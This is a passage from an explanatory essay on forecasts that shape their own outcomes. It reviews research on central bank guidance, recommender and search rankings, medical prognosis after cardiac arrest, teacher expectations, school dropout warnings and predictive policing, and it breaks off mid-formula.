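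Firms set prices, so their reactions are a more direct test of whether expected inflation produces actual inflation. In *Inflation Expectations and Firm Decisions* (2020), Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Tiziano Ropele used a survey in which the Bank of Italy repeatedly tells some firms, chosen at random, the latest inflation rate, but not others. When this information led firms to expect higher inflation, they raised their prices, borrowed more, and cut jobs and investment. When the European Central Bank's interest rates were at their lower limit, firms raised prices by more and no longer cut jobs.

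Because the survey chose the firms at random, this is good evidence for the self-fulfilling part of the Phillips curve. But the firms repeatedly received figures for past inflation, so a one-off official forecast might have much less effect.

Outside experiments, most people never see the message. In August 2020, the Fed announced that after a period of inflation below 2% it would aim for inflation moderately above 2% for some time. Coibion, Gorodnichenko and colleagues were surveying American households every day at the time (*Average Inflation Targeting and Household Expectations*). After the announcement, slightly more people said they had heard news about monetary policy, but the increase faded within a few days. Those who had heard the news were no more likely than others to identify the new strategy.

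In the 2018 experiment, the newspaper article had less than half the effect of the Fed's own statement, even though the statement is longer and much harder to read. People with no more than a high school education did not respond significantly to the article, although they responded strongly to most of the other information about inflation. A central bank that relies on the press to reach the public may therefore lose much of its influence.

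### When investors don't believe the forecast

Investors read central bank announcements, and some banks publish forecasts of their own interest rates. New Zealand has published a path for a 90-day interest rate since 1997. Norway has published a path for its policy rate since 2005, and Sweden since 2007. Svensson's *Forward Guidance* (2015) examines how closely investors' expectations matched these paths in Sweden, New Zealand and the United States. Svensson had been a deputy governor of Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, and had consistently voted against some of the policy he criticises.

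Svensson compares each published path with the path implied by market prices just before and just after publication. A match beforehand means the bank's decision was predictable, and a match afterwards means its forecast was credible. Measuring performativity requires checking whether market expectations moved towards the bank's path, because a forecast that investors had fully anticipated can be credible without changing those expectations on the day.

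Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, has had both successes and failures with its published interest rate forecasts. The first two and a half years went fairly well, and Svensson regards the forecast of February 2009, published in the middle of the financial crisis, as a great success. In September 2011, the Riksbank forecast that it would raise its rate by about 0.75 percentage points over the next six quarters. Investors expected a cut of about 0.75 points, and still did after seeing the forecast. The Riksbank then cut its rate by a full point, so its own forecast was off by about 1.75 points and investors' expectations by only about 0.25.

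Svensson blames the Riksbank's policy of "leaning against the wind", which meant trying to restrain borrowing by keeping rates higher than inflation and unemployment seemed to require. Investors evidently doubted that the bank would keep this up in a weak economy. Their doubt also made longer-term borrowing cheaper than the Riksbank intended, and Svensson thinks the economy badly needed that cheaper borrowing.

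If investors had believed the Riksbank's interest rate forecast, borrowing would have cost more and the economy would probably have been weaker. The bank would then have had even more reason to cut rates. Belief in the forecast might therefore have made it less accurate, even though the bank sets the rate it was forecasting.

In New Zealand, the market and the central bank disagreed less sharply. Market rates were once clearly higher than the bank intended and another time substantially lower. In the second case, the bank lowered its next published path roughly to what investors already expected. Any measure of a central bank's influence on the market therefore has to allow for the market's influence on the bank, because their expectations may agree when the bank has followed the market.

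Since January 2012, the Fed has published a chart of its policymakers' individual judgements about future interest rates. In the first two years, investors expected rates close to the middle of those judgements or a little lower. During 2014, investors' expectations fell increasingly far below the middle. The chart includes policymakers who have no vote on rates in a given year and shows each person's view separately, so investors had good reason to treat it as an outlook rather than a promise.

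### Optimism that ends in a downturn

Official growth forecasts can also affect an economy, and the effect may take years to appear. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts growth for its member countries, and a mission chief leads the staff working on each country. Beaudry and Willems (2022), in *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism*, found that some mission chiefs are systematically more optimistic than others. They argue that the IMF assigns chiefs to countries almost at random. The arrival of an optimist, which raises the growth forecast, is therefore a natural experiment.

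Countries with overly optimistic growth forecasts suffered economic contractions a few years later, probably because governments and private borrowers had borrowed too much, expecting growth to help them repay. Over this longer period the forecasts were self-defeating, although the extra borrowing may first have produced a boom that made them look right.

The American Economic Association's *How do overly optimistic growth forecasts affect a nation's economy?* uses Portugal to illustrate how optimism can lead to debt. In the early 2000s Portugal's economy was in a slump, but people expected closer integration with the rest of Europe to improve it. The government and the private sector borrowed heavily, and then the 2008 financial crisis hit. One country's experience isn't enough to determine how much of the optimism came from IMF forecasts.

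One weakness of the natural experiment is that mission chiefs also advise governments. An optimist might accept a budget deficit that a more cautious colleague would have criticised, and some of the later damage would then come from lenient advice. Even if the advice depends on the forecast, the study measures the effect of an optimistic mission chief, which could be larger than the effect of publishing an optimistic number.

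### Relying too much on the official figure

Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin argued in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002) that even an unbiased forecast can do harm if people give it too much weight. In their model, people want to judge the economy correctly, but, like the depositors in Merton's bank, they also want to do what others are doing. Each person has a private estimate and also sees a public forecast. Because everyone sees the same forecast, it also helps people predict how others will act, so they rely on it more than its accuracy justifies.

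The weight they give to the public forecast is

α / (α + β(1 − r))

where α is the precision of the public forecast and β is the precision of a private estimate. Precision is 1 divided by the variance of the errors. The number r, between 0 and 1, measures how much people care about matching each other.

Suppose private estimates have an error variance of 1, the central bank's forecast has an error variance of 16, and r is 0.75. Someone who cared only about accuracy would give the bank's forecast a weight of about 6%, but in the model people give it 20%. The average squared error of their decisions is then 1.28, compared with 1 if the bank had published nothing. Private errors largely cancel out across a population, but an error in the bank's forecast pushes everyone in the same direction.

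Svensson replied in 2006 that the model mostly supports publication. Publishing a forecast is worse than silence only if α is less than β(2r − 1). Since r cannot exceed 1, a public forecast that is at least as accurate as a typical private estimate never does harm in the model. If the bank's forecast in the example also had an error variance of 1, people would give it a weight of 80% when 50% would be best, but their average squared error would still fall to 0.68.

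The Fed's forecasts probably pass this test easily. They have been about as accurate as the Blue Chip average, and an average of about fifty forecasts usually beats most of the individual forecasts in it. In the model, an interest-rate path like the Riksbank's in September 2011 could do harm, but only if people give it weight, and Swedish investors gave it almost none.

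## Do recommender systems predict tastes or create them?

Video sites, online shops and dating apps use recommender systems, which are programs that predict how much each user will like each item, usually from what that user and similar users have clicked on, watched or rated before. The program first shows the items it predicts the user will like most. If it scores 10,000 films for a user whose screen has room for 20, she will probably never come across most of the others, even if she would have enjoyed them.

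*Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, cites estimates that recommendations could account for 10% to 30% of an online retailer's sales, and that Netflix customers might never have considered about two thirds of the films they rented without the system's recommendations. These figures don't show how many choices the systems changed, because a good recommender often suggests things that people would have found and bought anyway.

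Suppose a site puts a thriller at the top of a user's screen with a predicted rating of 4.5 stars. The user may click on it because it is at the top (exposure). They may give it 4 stars when they would otherwise have given it 3, because the displayed rating influenced them (suggestion). Or they may come to like thrillers and keep choosing them after the site stops recommending them (a lasting change of taste). All three effects make the prediction look more accurate, but only the last would mean the system had created a taste.

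Experiments provide good evidence that recommender systems affect what people see and influence them by suggestion. There is much less evidence that they have a lasting effect on people's tastes, partly because most experiments end within a few weeks.

### Why click records don't settle the question

Suppose two videos are equally good, and 60% of users click on whichever is on top while the rest click on the other. For every 100 users, a site that puts video A on top will record 60 clicks for A and 40 for B, which will seem to confirm that A belongs there. If the site had put B on top, the clicks would have favored B, so either ranking produces data that supports it. The site would also have recorded 60 clicks for A if position made no difference and 60% of users preferred A.

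Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, explain why it is often hard to tell whether a recommender's score influenced a user's click or only predicted it. A model's score normally changes only when something about the user or the item changes, so ordinary records can't show whether the click was caused by the score or by that other change. Researchers can separate the two if the site adds some randomness to its predictions. Rounding can also help, because two nearly identical users may then see different ratings. Both methods require a record of what the site predicted.

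Ignoring a prediction's effect on the outcome leads to errors when the model changes. In a simple case, the outcome is what would have happened without the prediction plus α times the prediction. If α is 0.2 and a new model scores a video 30 points higher than the old one did, the outcome will be 6 points higher than an estimate based on the old records.

### Eight charts for the same songs

Outside researchers can seldom change a company's predictions, so some have built their own websites. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a music site where 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a website for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. In this experiment, which became known as Music Lab, some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers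 randomly assigned the others to eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero.

Visitors can treat a download count as a forecast of what they will like, though it is not a personal prediction, and many recommenders use popularity in their scores. In all eight worlds, the popular songs were more popular, and the unpopular ones less popular, than among people who chose without seeing the counts. A song's share of downloads also varied more from world to world than chance alone would explain. The best songs, judged by the choices of people who saw no counts, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, which ranked 26th among people who saw no counts, first in one world and 40th in another.

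The researchers ran the experiment twice, with different layouts. In the first version, each visitor saw the songs in a random order, so popular songs had no advantage from their position. The download counts alone still made success more unequal and harder to predict. In the second, visitors who saw the counts also saw the songs listed from most to least downloaded, and both effects were larger.

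Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalysed the data by treating each download as two decisions, first to listen to a song and then to keep it. They found that other people's choices affected only the decision to listen, so there was no sign that the charts changed what people liked once they had heard it. Someone with time for only a few of 48 unknown songs can reasonably start with the ones that others have downloaded.

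The inverted-ranking music experiment mentioned earlier was a 2008 follow-up by Salganik and Watts with 12,207 participants. They showed some participants false download counts, swapping the top song's count with the 48th's, the second's with the 47th's, and so on. The very best songs recovered, but for most songs the false popularity became real over time. Popularity was also less closely related to how much people liked the songs, and people downloaded fewer songs overall, presumably because many first heard songs they didn't like.

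*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, which reanalyses earlier experiments, argues that an inferior option with an accidental lead in popularity will usually lose it. A field experiment supports this for products that people already know. In *Culling the Herd* (2016), Godinho de Matos, Ferreira and colleagues changed the positions of films ranked by peer rating in a video-on-demand store. The false positions influenced customers, but their later ratings fairly quickly returned the films to roughly their true places. The researchers suggest that customers knew more about these films from other sources than the teenagers knew about the songs.

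### One false vote

Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested how false votes affected later ones on a live news site where users voted comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 comments to receive a false up-vote, a false down-vote or neither as soon as they appeared. According to MIT News, a false up-vote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote for the comment and raised final ratings by an average of 25%.

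The false down-vote attracted more down-votes, but it also attracted up-votes from people who seemed to be correcting it. The review *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* reports that the net effect was slightly positive but not statistically significant. Only the falsely positive forecast was therefore self-fulfilling on this site.

Part of the explanation may be that any unusual score draws attention. If 80% of all votes on a site are up-votes, each extra voter it attracts adds 0.6 points to a comment's score on average, even if nobody has changed their opinion. Duncan Watts, one of the Music Lab researchers, similarly suggested that the asymmetry might come from a generally positive mood on this particular site.

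But attention doesn't explain everything. According to Taylor's (2013) summary of the study, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, the altered votes brought in more voters, but there was little sign that they brought in different kinds of voters. The researchers followed the same users over time and found that the proportion of up-votes changed within groups of users, so at least some people's judgements had changed. False up-votes had a lasting effect on comments about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about economics, IT or general news.

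### A false prediction about your own taste

A vote count shows what other people thought, whereas a recommender often shows users a prediction of their own opinion. In 2011, Adomavicius and colleagues tested whether such predictions affect people's ratings. In their first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known television comedy. Most of them saw an invented prediction of their own rating, either 1.5 or 4.5 out of 5, before rating it. A second experiment used real predictions that the researchers had raised or lowered, and in a third, people rated jokes.

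In all three, Adomavicius and colleagues found that people's ratings moved towards the displayed prediction. The effect increased fairly steadily with the size of the distortion. The researchers told some participants that the system was still in early development and its prediction only tentative, which let them separate the effect of the number from that of trust in the system. An earlier study had found a similar effect on memory. People re-rating a film scored it higher if the site showed them a prediction one point above their original rating, and lower if the prediction was one point below.

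When people shift their ratings towards a displayed prediction, the recommender looks more accurate than it is. Suppose someone would have given a programme 3 stars, but the system displays a prediction of 4 and she moves a quarter of the way towards it. Her rating is then 3.25, and the system's error falls from 1 star to 0.75 even though its prediction hasn't changed. Engineers may also use her inflated rating when they next retrain the system.

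A viewer who gives a programme a higher rating may not have enjoyed it more. She may not have had a precise opinion, and the displayed prediction may have helped her choose a rating. To find out whether her taste had changed, researchers would need to see what she chose later, without a prediction on the screen.

### The 90% matches that weren't

The dating site OkCupid tested false predictions on its users. It calculated a match percentage for each pair from their answers to questions. In July 2014 its co-founder Christian Rudder disclosed in a blog post, *We Experiment On Human Beings!*, that the site had told some pairs with a true match of about 30% that they were a 90% match. It had also told some good matches that they were bad ones.

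Rudder reported how often a first message led to a conversation of at least four messages. For true 30% matches, the rate was 10% when the site displayed 30% and 17% when it displayed 90%. For true 90% matches, the rate was 16% when the site displayed 30% and 20% when it displayed 90%. A 30% match displayed as 90% was therefore about as likely to lead to such a conversation as a 90% match displayed as 30%.

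These figures also suggest that roughly half of the formula's apparent ability to predict conversations came from users believing it. When the site displayed the true match score, good matches were 10 percentage points more likely than bad ones to have a conversation. Changing only the displayed score made a difference of 7 points for bad matches and 4 points for good ones.

A company blog post is weak evidence for such a precise conclusion. Rudder did not publish the number of people in each group or a margin of error. With 100 first messages per group, a difference between 10% and 17% could easily be due to chance, but with 1,000 it almost certainly would not be. OkCupid also chose which of its many experiments to disclose. Rudder was defending online experiments after a public outcry over one at Facebook, and he had a book about the site's data coming out that September. The result is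 harder to dismiss as advertising because it was slightly embarrassing for a company whose main attraction was its matching formula. But nobody outside the company could check it, and an exchange of four messages does not show that a relationship followed.

### How much a platform can move people

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a way to measure how far a platform can change people's behaviour through its predictions. They take a group of people and a set of changes that the platform could make, such as different rankings. For each possible change, they consider how much each person's behaviour would differ from what it is now, and average this over the group. Performative power is the largest of these averages:

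P = max over f of (1/n) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here n is the number of people, z(u) is what person u does now, and z_f(u) is what that person would do if the platform switched to f. E is the expected value, and "dist" is any suitable measure of the difference between the two behaviors, such as minutes of viewing.

Suppose four viewers watch 0, 10, 20 and 30 minutes of sport a day, and under another ranking they would watch 10, 10, 10 and 30. Total viewing is the same, but two viewers change by 10 minutes each, an average of 5 minutes across the four. The platform's performative power is therefore at least 5 minutes per person, and it may be higher because some other change might have a larger effect. Investigators can measure this minimum without knowing how the algorithm works or what the company wants to achieve.

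The definition also applies to content creators, who may change the length or subject of their videos to suit the ranking. In a simple model, Hardt and colleagues find that a firm has more performative power if it can personalise its decisions, and less if users can go elsewhere. Two firms that offer perfect substitutes may have no performative power.

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured how much a search engine's ranking, which reflects a prediction of which results users will find relevant, influences what they click. Eighty-five volunteers installed a browser extension and searched as usual for up to five months. Before each page of results appeared, the extension randomly either left it unchanged or rearranged it, for example by swapping the first two results. It recorded 56,971 clicks, nearly all on Google.

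Google's top result received 43% of clicks in its normal place. When the extension moved it down one place, its share fell to 24%, a loss of 44% of its clicks. When the extension moved it down two places, its share fell to about 16%. The second result lost 39% of its clicks when it moved down to third. The top result received about 80% more clicks in first place than in second, compared with the 21% that Hardt and colleagues cite for search advertisements.

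Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average, so click data would have seemed to confirm each of the rankings, as with the two equally good videos. But the result Google had ranked first received more clicks in the top position than the other results did when they were there. Google's ranking therefore contained information about what people wanted, but position greatly exaggerated the differences.

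The researchers designed the experiment with an antitrust case in mind. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for moving rival price-comparison sites down its search results while displaying its own service in a prominent box. When the experiment moved the first ordinary result down one place on pages that also showed shopping boxes and advertisements, that result lost 66% of its clicks. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use the findings to estimate how much of a rival's traffic Google could redirect. If 80% of the rival's visitors come from Google, 70% of those arrive when the site is in the top two positions, and the site loses a little over half of those clicks, Google can redirect about 30% of its traffic. The 80% is close to a figure in the Commission's decision, but the 70% is only an assumption.

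The researchers had contacted the volunteers personally, so the sample may not be typical. The results for Bing also come from only about 600 searches. The rearrangements were small enough that people in an early test didn't seem to notice them. An experiment on Bing in the Commission's investigation, however, had to stop after a week because users reacted to the poorer results. A search engine can therefore redirect many clicks with small changes, but it might lose users if it kept showing them bad results.

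### Do recommendations change opinions?

Many people worry more about recommendations changing what users believe than about their effect on momentary choices such as clicks. Researchers have studied political opinion more carefully than taste, though the two are different. Recommenders usually predict clicks or viewing time, so a change in opinion makes a prediction self-fulfilling only if it leads the user to click on or watch more of what the system recommends.

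*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Naijia Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments on whether recommendations radicalise people. Nearly 9,000 participants used an imitation of YouTube with real videos. The researchers altered YouTube's own recommendations to make them politically balanced or slanted to one side. Even heavily slanted recommendations had little effect on participants' views about policy.

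This is good evidence against large, immediate effects. But the exposure was short, and the researchers acknowledge that academic experiments of a practical size cannot detect very small effects. Small effects could accumulate over years of daily use, or they could fade, as the effect of telling households about official inflation forecasts did.

Another 2025 experiment did find an effect after ten days. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange the feeds of 1,256 users of X, formerly Twitter, during the 2024 American election campaign. Showing people more or fewer posts hostile to the other party or to democratic principles changed their feelings about that party by about two points on a 100-point scale. The researchers selected posts for their hostility, whereas Liu and colleagues varied the political slant of ordinary videos and measured views on policy. The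 two results are therefore compatible, and the content of recommendations probably matters as well as how one-sided they are.

Experiments on whole feeds also seemed to give conflicting results until recently. During the 2020 election, researchers working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. After three months, they found no significant effect on political attitudes. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), by Germain Gauthier and colleagues, reports a seven-week experiment in 2023 that switched some users' algorithmic feeds on and others' off. Switching the algorithm on moved people towards more conservative positions on several current issues, though it did not significantly change which party they identified with. Switching it off had no comparable effect on opinions, which is consistent with the Meta result.

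Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason for the difference. The algorithm promoted conservative content, which led users to follow conservative activists. They kept following those accounts after the algorithm was switched off, so their feeds still contained the activists' posts. An experiment that only turns off a recommender can therefore miss the recommender's earlier effects. Researchers may also mistake those effects for the user's own taste, because the accounts she follows look like her free choice even if she first found them through a recommendation.

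## What happens when a prediction decides how a person is treated?

A user can ignore a film that a recommender suggests. People have less say when a prediction about them goes to a doctor, a teacher or a police force, who may act on it without telling them. Acting on the prediction can also remove the evidence that would have shown it was wrong.

After a cardiac arrest, a forecast of death can lead doctors to withdraw life support, which makes death almost certain. Teachers' expectations usually have small effects on their pupils, and Wisconsin's warnings about likely dropouts may have had no effect. Police forecasts could in principle keep confirming themselves, but most of the evidence for that comes from simulations.

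### Life support after a cardiac arrest

A cardiac arrest cuts off the brain's oxygen, and many resuscitated patients remain in a coma. Doctors use reflexes, brain scans, blood tests and electrical recordings to predict whether the patient will recover. If the outlook is poor, they and the family often agree to withdraw life support. According to *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Comatose Adult Survivors of Cardiac Arrest*, withdrawal of life support is the most common cause of death after cardiac arrest in the United States and occurs in 40% to 80% of comatose survivors.

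*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes Hans, a 62-year-old whose doctors and family withdraw life support after tests indicate a poor prognosis. Their decision may be reasonable, but if the prognosis was wrong, nobody will find out. His death also adds to the records of patients who had those results and died, so the next doctor has more reason to trust the tests.

For patients who have had a cardiac arrest, guidelines recommend waiting at least 72 hours before making a prognosis. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) covers 2,391 patients at one American centre. Doctors who withdrew life support because they expected severe brain damage did so after a median of 76 hours. Of the patients who woke up and survived, a quarter took 91 hours or more to wake.

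Elmer and colleagues also asked 38 experts to review the 1,431 patients who had died after a withdrawal of life support, or from organ failure or another arrest, with three or four experts reviewing each case. In 64% of cases, at least one reviewer thought the patient would have had a 1% or better chance of recovery with continued treatment, and in 16% all of them thought so. With a threshold of 10%, the figures fall to 14% and about 1%. The experts knew that these patients had died, and many had presumably trained in hospitals where withdrawal is common, so their estimates may be too pessimistic. An earlier study, which NEJM Journal Watch summarises, estimated that 26% of patients could have survived if doctors had delayed withdrawal, and that 16% could have survived neurologically intact.

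Researchers can check prognoses more directly in places where doctors rarely withdraw life support. In a South Korean registry of 1,373 patients, doctors withdrew it from only 12. *External validation of the 2020 ERC/ESICM prognostication strategy algorithm after cardiac arrest* (Youn, Park and colleagues, 2022) examined 660 patients from this registry who were still unconscious on the fourth day. Six months later, 108 of them had recovered well. European guidelines consider a poor outcome likely if a patient has at least two of six bad signs. None of the 108 met that standard, while about 60% of the patients who did badly met it. Single signs were less reliable; an early brain scan had looked bad in 9 of the 99 scanned patients who recovered.

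A German study found similar results but also shows the danger of deciding early. In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) followed 101 patients who were still comatose after three days and did not have life support withdrawn in the first four weeks. Sixteen of them had two or more bad signs by day 14, and none of those 16 had a good outcome a year later. But of the patients assessed in the first week, one with two bad signs later recovered, as did 5 of the 24 who had lost their pupil and corneal reflexes. Most withdrawals of life support happen between the third and tenth days.

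These studies suggest that a strict prognosis, based on several signs and repeated tests, mostly predicts the outcome rather than causing it. They don't show that it is always right, since finding no recoveries among 16 patients is compatible with a true recovery rate of up to about 20%. Doctors in South Korea may also treat patients less intensively when they think the case is hopeless. A prognosis is more likely to be self-fulfilling for patients whose doctors decide within a few days or rely on one sign, and for the many who never meet the strict standard for either a good or a bad prognosis.

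### How a harmful model can look accurate

Hospitals also use statistical models to decide who gets treatment. They often judge a model by whether its predictions stay accurate after doctors start using it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves that a model can pass this test while making patients worse off.

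In their example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain late-stage cancer. The treatment has severe side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for the patients it expects to live longest. A model correctly predicts that patients with slow-growing tumours live longer, so the hospital stops treating patients with fast-growing ones. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The following numbers are invented to show the effect.

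| | Slow-growing tumour | Fast-growing tumour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Alive after six months if everyone is treated | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Alive after six months if nobody is treated | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Alive after six months if only slow-growing tumours are treated | 60 | 20 | 80 |

The new policy causes 20 more deaths and prevents none. Yet if the model predicts that patients with slow-growing tumours will live and the others will die, its predictions are right for 120 of the 200 patients before the change and 140 after it. The AUC, the usual measure in medicine, also rises from 0.60 to 0.71. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better outlook than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half.

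A helpful policy can also make a model less accurate. Suppose the hospital had treated nobody before it began using the same model to find the patients at greatest risk. Treating those with fast-growing tumours would save 20 lives, but the AUC would fall from 0.71 to 0.60. A manager who looked only at accuracy would keep the harmful policy and drop this one.

Checking the model's calibration instead, meaning whether its percentages match what happens, would catch the harm in this example. The model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of survival, but only 20% survived, so it was no longer calibrated. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model which is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it cannot have changed any patient group's outcomes. Either the treatment stayed the same, or it changed only where it made no difference. A loss of calibration therefore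 shows that something has changed, but not whether the model was responsible.

Retraining the model on the latest records would hide the problem again. The new version would correctly give patients with fast-growing tumours a 20% chance of survival and remain perfectly calibrated while the hospital kept withholding a treatment that could double that chance.

The proof covers a simple situation, with two kinds of patient and a hospital that used to treat everybody or nobody. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that the problem also arises with treatment effects of ordinary size, but they do not measure how often it happens in real hospitals. Doctors do sometimes follow this kind of policy. In small-cell lung cancer, they use prognostic scores to avoid aggressive treatment for patients with a poor outlook, because they expect it to be futile. If they are right, the policy spares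 patients needless suffering, but they cannot learn from the score's accuracy whether the treatment would have been futile.

To find out whether a model helps, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving it to some randomly chosen doctors and not to others, then comparing how the two groups' patients fare.

### Teachers and "bloomers"

Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson ran the best-known experiment of this kind in a Californian primary school and described it in *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968). They gave the pupils an intelligence test and told teachers that it could identify children who were about to "bloom". In fact, they had picked the bloomers, about a fifth of the pupils, at random.

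A year later, the bloomers' IQ scores had risen by about 12 points and the other children's by about 8. Almost all the difference came from the youngest pupils. In the first grade, the bloomers gained about 15 points more than their classmates, but there were only seven bloomers in that grade.

The psychologist Robert Thorndike argued that the test was unsuitable for such young children. One ordinary class had started with an average reasoning IQ of about 31, which would indicate severe intellectual disability. This suggests that the test was not measuring these children properly, so their gains are hard to interpret. Random selection doesn't fix that problem, and with seven children, one or two unusual scores can change the average a lot.

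Later experiments found smaller effects. The pooled estimate of 0.32 standard deviations (about 5 IQ points) comes from studies in which researchers misled teachers at the start of the school year. Teachers who already know a child have less reason to believe a researcher's list. Biggs points out that teachers may also have become suspicious of such lists after newspapers reported the first experiment.

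Lee Jussim and Kent Harber reviewed the research in 2005 and concluded that teachers' expectations do fulfil themselves, but that the effects are typically small and tend to fade over the years. The effects may be much larger for pupils from stigmatised groups. Most expectations were fairly accurate, as in the Michigan schools.

Biggs also reports that overestimates seem to affect pupils more than underestimates do, and that weaker pupils are more sensitive to expectations than stronger ones. If so, mistaken expectations in ordinary classrooms may help more than they harm. In Israeli army experiments, the average effect of expectations on trainees was 0.86 standard deviations, far larger than in schools. This may be partly because instructors have more control over recruits than teachers have over pupils.

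### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Many American schools now receive computer-generated predictions as well. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department estimated every middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time, using more than 40 facts about the pupil and school. Schools could look up the scores online, and the department advised them to focus first on pupils in the high-risk group.

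The predictions ranked pupils well by risk. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) found in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* that nearly 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 70% of the high-risk group. But these figures cannot show whether the warnings helped, because a high-risk pupil who graduated on time thanks to a warning would have looked like a false alarm.

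Perdomo and colleagues therefore compared pupils whose scores were just on either side of the line between risk groups. These pupils were nearly identical, but schools saw different labels for them. The higher-risk label appeared to raise the chance of graduating on time by about 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2% fall to a 12% rise. A 5-point rise would be worthwhile in a group where 30% do not graduate on time, but the data are compatible with no effect.

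Some former pupils feared that the label itself would do harm. In The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), Kennise Perry, a former pupil, said that with a "high risk" listing, "you're already labeling them". The confidence interval suggests that a large fall in graduation is unlikely for pupils near the high-risk cutoff, but it is weak evidence about pupils with much worse scores. Graduation rates also don't measure how pupils feel about being labelled.

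The warnings may have changed little because schools had no clear plan for using them. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department did not prescribe how schools should act on a score, and nobody systematically recorded what schools did. Perdomo and colleagues also describe a 2014 randomised trial of early warning systems in 73 schools across three Midwestern states. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly, but suspensions and low grades had not.

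More accurate individual predictions would probably not have helped much either. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts, and Perdomo and colleagues calculate that choosing pupils by school and district would have worked as well as choosing them by their personal scores. Finding help that worked and paying for it was the harder problem.

### Patrols and crime records

Some police forces use records of past crimes to forecast where the next ones will happen, and send patrols there. Officers record offences they come across, so an area with more patrols can have more recorded crime even if its residents commit no more offences than anyone else.

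Suppose two districts each have 100 offences a month. Residents report 40 in each, and a patrol discovers 20 more in whichever district it visits. If the patrol starts in the north, the records show 60 offences there and 40 in the south, so the software sends it north again. If it had started in the south, the software would have kept sending it there. Either forecast produces records that seem to confirm it, even though both districts have the same amount of crime. The distortion is worse for drug offences, which residents seldom report. If they reported none, the records would show 20 offences in one district and none in the other.

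Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a published crime-forecasting algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California, in *To predict and serve?* (2016). It repeatedly chose neighbourhoods where police had already recorded many drug offences, although estimates based on a national survey suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly. When Lum and Isaac added simulated offences in the places the algorithm had chosen, it concentrated on those places even more. Danielle Ensign and colleagues showed mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018) how patrols can keep returning to the same area regardless of the true crime rates. Reports from residents reduce this effect but don't always remove it.

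The Oakland records are real, but the feedback in both studies is simulated. Neither followed a police force that was acting on the forecasts.

In a randomised trial in Los Angeles, police officers received maps of predicted crime, made by an algorithm on some days and by human analysts on others. George Mohler and colleagues reported in 2015 that patrols guided by the algorithm reduced crime by an average of 7.4%. The trial covered burglary and car crime, which victims often report themselves, so the records depended less on where officers went. The forecasts seem to have been partly self-defeating for these crimes, which is what the police would want. Some of the researchers had a financial interest in the result because they had co-founded a company that sold such software.

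A later analysis of the Los Angeles trial found more arrests in the places the algorithm picked, but not after adjusting for their higher crime rates. The racial mix of people arrested did not differ significantly between days when police used the algorithm's maps and days when they used the analysts' maps, which is some reassurance that the algorithm was no worse. But the analysts also worked from police records, so a bias that affected both sets of maps would not show up in the comparison.

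In 2013 Chicago's police tried out a list of 426 people whom a model had rated most likely to be involved in gun violence. Jessica Saunders and colleagues (2016) compared them with similar people who were not on the list. People on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Officers may have used the list to look for suspects, or the model may have used information about these people that the comparison left out. The arrests would count as correct predictions in either case.

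## What decides the direction and size of the effect?

A prognosis of death after a cardiac arrest can lead doctors to withdraw life support and so cause the death, while burglary forecasts in Los Angeles seem to have prevented some burglaries. The slope of the response function R measures both effects. It is how far the outcome moves when the published forecast moves by one point. The slope is positive if a forecast is self-fulfilling, negative if it is self-defeating, and zero if the forecast has no effect on the outcome, as with predictions of when Halley's comet will return.

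The direction depends mainly on whether people gain by doing what others do or by doing the opposite, and on whether those who dislike the predicted outcome can prevent it. The size is harder to establish. Most of the well-measured effects are modest, and hardly any study has measured how much the outcome changes as the forecast changes.

### What the slope does to a mistake

Suppose a forecaster publishes a figure that is too high by e. If the slope is s, the mistake moves the outcome by

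R(p + e) − R(p) = s × e

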